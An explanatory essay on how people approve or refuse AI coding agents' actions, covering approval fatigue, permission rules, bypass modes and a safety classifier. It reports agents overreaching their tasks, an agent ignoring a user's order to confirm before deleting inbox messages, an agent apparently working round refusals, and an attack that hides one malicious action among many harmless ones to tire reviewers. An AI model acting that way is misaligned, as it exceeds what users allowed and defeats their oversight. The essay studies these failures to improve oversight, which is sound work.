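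This is only a rough indication of sensitivity, because the two rates come from different people doing different work. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Their D was 0.13 if they refused 1 per cent of these, but 0 if they refused 13.6 per cent. The figure from ordinary use includes any harmful requests that users approved, and some refusals have nothing to do with danger, such as when a user has changed her mind about the task. It also leaves out actions that ran without a prompt because users had turned the prompts off, and those users may be the least inclined to read them.

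Users seem much more willing to refuse a plan, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presents for approval. A plan describes in words what the agent will do, so users can compare it with what they want, and rejecting it may just mean asking for a change. The figure shows that users do say no, but not that they would notice a danger in a plan.

### An assistant that exceeds its task

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both approval rates in the same people. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and related errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks. The other 7 went beyond them, such as attempts to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and announce publicly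 that the user was travelling.

One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions and 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones (96 of 238), so their D was about 0.54. Their detection rate was about 60 per cent, more than four times that of Anthropic's testers.

Approval rates varied greatly by action. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 7 approved the public post. Excluding the call lowers the approval rate for overreaching actions to 32 per cent. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, so participants who approved the call may have wanted the help, whereas few developers would want a clearly dangerous command.

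The experiments differ in several other ways that could explain the gap:

- Task: Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and the prompts interrupted it. Yan's participants had nothing to do but supervise the assistant.
- People: Anthropic used professional testers and Yan used people without a software background. This makes the gap more surprising, since the testers should have been better able to understand what they were approving.
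- Prompts: Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, amount or data involved. Anthropic's testers had to judge a command.
- Frequency: More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of other prompts. As the baggage-screening experiments showed, people miss more targets when targets are rare.

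Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so we can't say how much each one matters.

Yan also tested two ways of asking people less often. For a second group of 44, a model allowed 8 of the necessary actions and passed the other 10 actions, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. The remaining 35 participants wrote rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

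| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model first, then participant | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules, then participant | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act, and they usually approved the action then. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. We should be cautious about comparing approval rates between the groups, because the rule-writers saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask". The difference in how much overreach the groups blocked overall is more reliable. After adjustment, the rule-writers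 blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action.

The rule-writers sometimes approved actions they had said the assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants how the assistant should handle some example actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the same overreaching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Yet participants in all three groups reported a high level of control.

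### Better information at the gate

Yan's plain-language prompts may have helped people notice overreach. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested this kind of effect directly by giving different prompts to different reviewers. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the report it is about to send. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

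Each group of 20 volunteers saw one of four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the call. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence, stating, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Volunteers had to decide for themselves whether this broke the user's restriction.

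| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | D | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 | 23 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 | 39 s |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 | 33 s |

Reviewers therefore made better decisions with fuller prompts. They also refused slightly more acceptable requests, but D rose at every step, so they weren't just becoming more suspicious of everything. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and it is less clear that arranging the facts around the consequence helped. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the consequence approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those who had the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When a violation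 depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

These detection rates are probably higher than a company would see with the same prompts at work. Half of the requests were malicious, and the volunteers had only 12 to consider. A reviewer with 600 requests would need five and a half hours to answer them at 33 seconds each.

People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines 71 cases in which an agent's work contained a defect that gave no warning, such as faulty refund logic. Participants found evidence of the defect in 35 cases, understood what it meant in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. In a second round, they were about as likely to make additional checks, but they did better because they checked the right things and understood the results.

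### What happens when reviewers tire?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks whether an agent becomes safer if its reviewer sees fewer requests. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand as safe, in need of approval or to be blocked, and had a language model give the less obvious ones a risk score, while fixed rules scored the clear cases. A guard lets actions below a chosen score go ahead and sends the rest to a reviewer. The scores are real outputs, but the reviewer is simulated. Her reliability after ℓ reviews is

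r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests she can review before she starts to tire. She makes no mistakes up to that point, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request until she reaches 20 per cent.

If C is 25 and the guard sends the reviewer every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions get through. If it sends her 64 per cent of the actions, that figure falls to 42 per cent, including the dangerous actions that the guard misses. Beyond a certain point, therefore, more review makes the simulated system less safe. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people.

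In another simulation, an attacker exploits the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the guard sends her 88 per cent of harmless actions, she tires enough that the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If it sends her only 26 per cent, the attack fails until the attacker adds roughly 100 harmless actions. Turan also reports that three reviewers agreed only moderately about which of the 125 actions are risky, but these reviewers were personas simulated with a language model.

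Anthropic's experiment provides a partial check on these assumptions. The testers' detection rate fell as the prompts accumulated, but it was only 17 per cent early on. Even if nobody had tired and that rate had held, they would have approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Sending them fewer requests might have prevented the later decline, but it wouldn't have fixed the low detection rate they started with.

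*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes measures against fatigue, including moving reviewers between tasks, dropping targets that reward output volume and tracking how acceptance rates change as people tire. A rising acceptance rate could be a sign of fatigue, but it could also mean that the agent has improved.

### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how software practitioners think about these decisions. The researchers interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

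Most of them (76.6 per cent) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. If people do this reliably, an overall approval rate understates how sensitive they are to risk, because they save their attention for the requests that need it. But most of the testers approved Anthropic's dangerous command, which was just the kind of request that should have attracted attention.

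The survey can't establish how often people read commands, because all the answers are self-reported and the respondents were volunteers from professional networks and online communities. People may also read a command without understanding it. One interviewee described an agent doing something different from what they expected when they approved the action.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. Some interviewees click through familiar prompts, and one often approves without much thought when rushing to deliver. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, particularly in tools that use past decisions to handle future requests automatically.

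A refusal may not stop the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or had got round the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. A refusal to let the agent read a password file, for example, could also rule out any other step that needs the password.

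### Actions that need no fresh approval

Users can avoid prompts altogether by giving a standing permission, such as "don't ask again", or by starting the agent in a bypass mode that skips permission checks. This is different from approving every request. Let G be 1 if the user has already given a permission that covers the action, and let Y be the answer she gives, or would give if the software asked. The equation for the action becomes

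A = R and (G or Y).

When G is 0, the gate works as before. When G is 1, the action goes ahead even under do(Y = 0), so a fresh approval is no longer a but-for cause of the action. A user who approves every request and a user in bypass mode let the same actions through, but only the first user's approvals are necessary for those actions.

The earlier permission may not be necessary either. If we set G to 0, the software asks the user. A constant approver would approve the action, so it would happen without her standing permission. But if a careful reviewer would have refused the action, her standing permission is a but-for cause of it. The setting therefore removes no protection when it replaces a reviewer who approves everything, but removes a lot when it replaces a good one.

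According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. About 5 per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

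People use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, the share was over 40 per cent. Anthropic sees this as growing trust, but it could also come from the fatigue that Salerno's interviewees described. Usage figures can't show which explanation is right.

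Some of the worst accidents happen without anyone approving the specific action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, including by wiping drives, overwriting source code and leaking passwords. Some reports describe actual harm, and others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt left out information the user needed, with some cases in both groups. For example, a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

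In many of these cases nobody asked a reviewer, so better reviewers would not have been enough. The counts don't show how often reviewers fail, because when a reviewer refuses a dangerous command, there is no accident to report, and nobody knows how many harmless actions took place in the same period.

A person may also think she has a gate when she doesn't. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. No software held the deletions until she approved them, so the check depended on the model following her instruction.

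Zhong and colleagues propose asking for approval later, when the effects are visible. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate from the user's real files until she reviews and accepts them, so she would make one decision about a list of changed files instead of many decisions about commands. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and undo them. Agents noticed and corrected the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and YoloFS held the changes from the other 3 for the user to review. A user who approves everything could still accept the whole list. Some effects also can't be undone, such as an agent reading a secret, so YoloFS still asks for approval before the agent reads sensitive files.

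### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Anthropic has chosen to replace most of the prompts with the classifier, which it began making the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Harmless tools and edits inside the project go ahead without a check, and the classifier judges other actions, such as shell commands. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't influence the classifier, as it could the surface reader in the earlier example.

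On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. Combining these rates gives a D of about 0.83, though the sample of harmful actions is small and comes from a different set than the harmless ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to it overwriting the project's shared history.

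Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model labelled 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so differences between the users or their work may explain some of the gap. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

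The classifier's answer is much more sensitive to danger than the testers' answers were, but most actions don't need human approval. This is the reverse of the constant approver, whose approval is needed but doesn't depend on the danger. In A = R and Y, Y is now the classifier's answer, and do(S = 1) would usually change it. The user can still stop an agent she is watching, which makes her what Baum and Laux call a switch and no longer a gate. Whether the system follows human reasons depends on how the whole system works, including how well the classifier interprets the user's messages.

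The case for the classifier is weaker if the alternative is a reviewer who reads carefully. Anthropic says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The invented careful reviewer has a detection rate of 80 per cent, close to the classifier's 83 per cent. But none of the groups in the three experiments reached 80 per cent, even when half of the requests were malicious and the prompt stated the consequences.

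People still make some decisions under the new arrangement. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. These prompts should be rarer and more likely to involve real danger, so people might read them more carefully. Yan's second group worked under a similar arrangement. A model had already allowed 8 of the 18 actions, and 7 of the 10 it passed to them were overreach. They still approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who had to decide on all 18.
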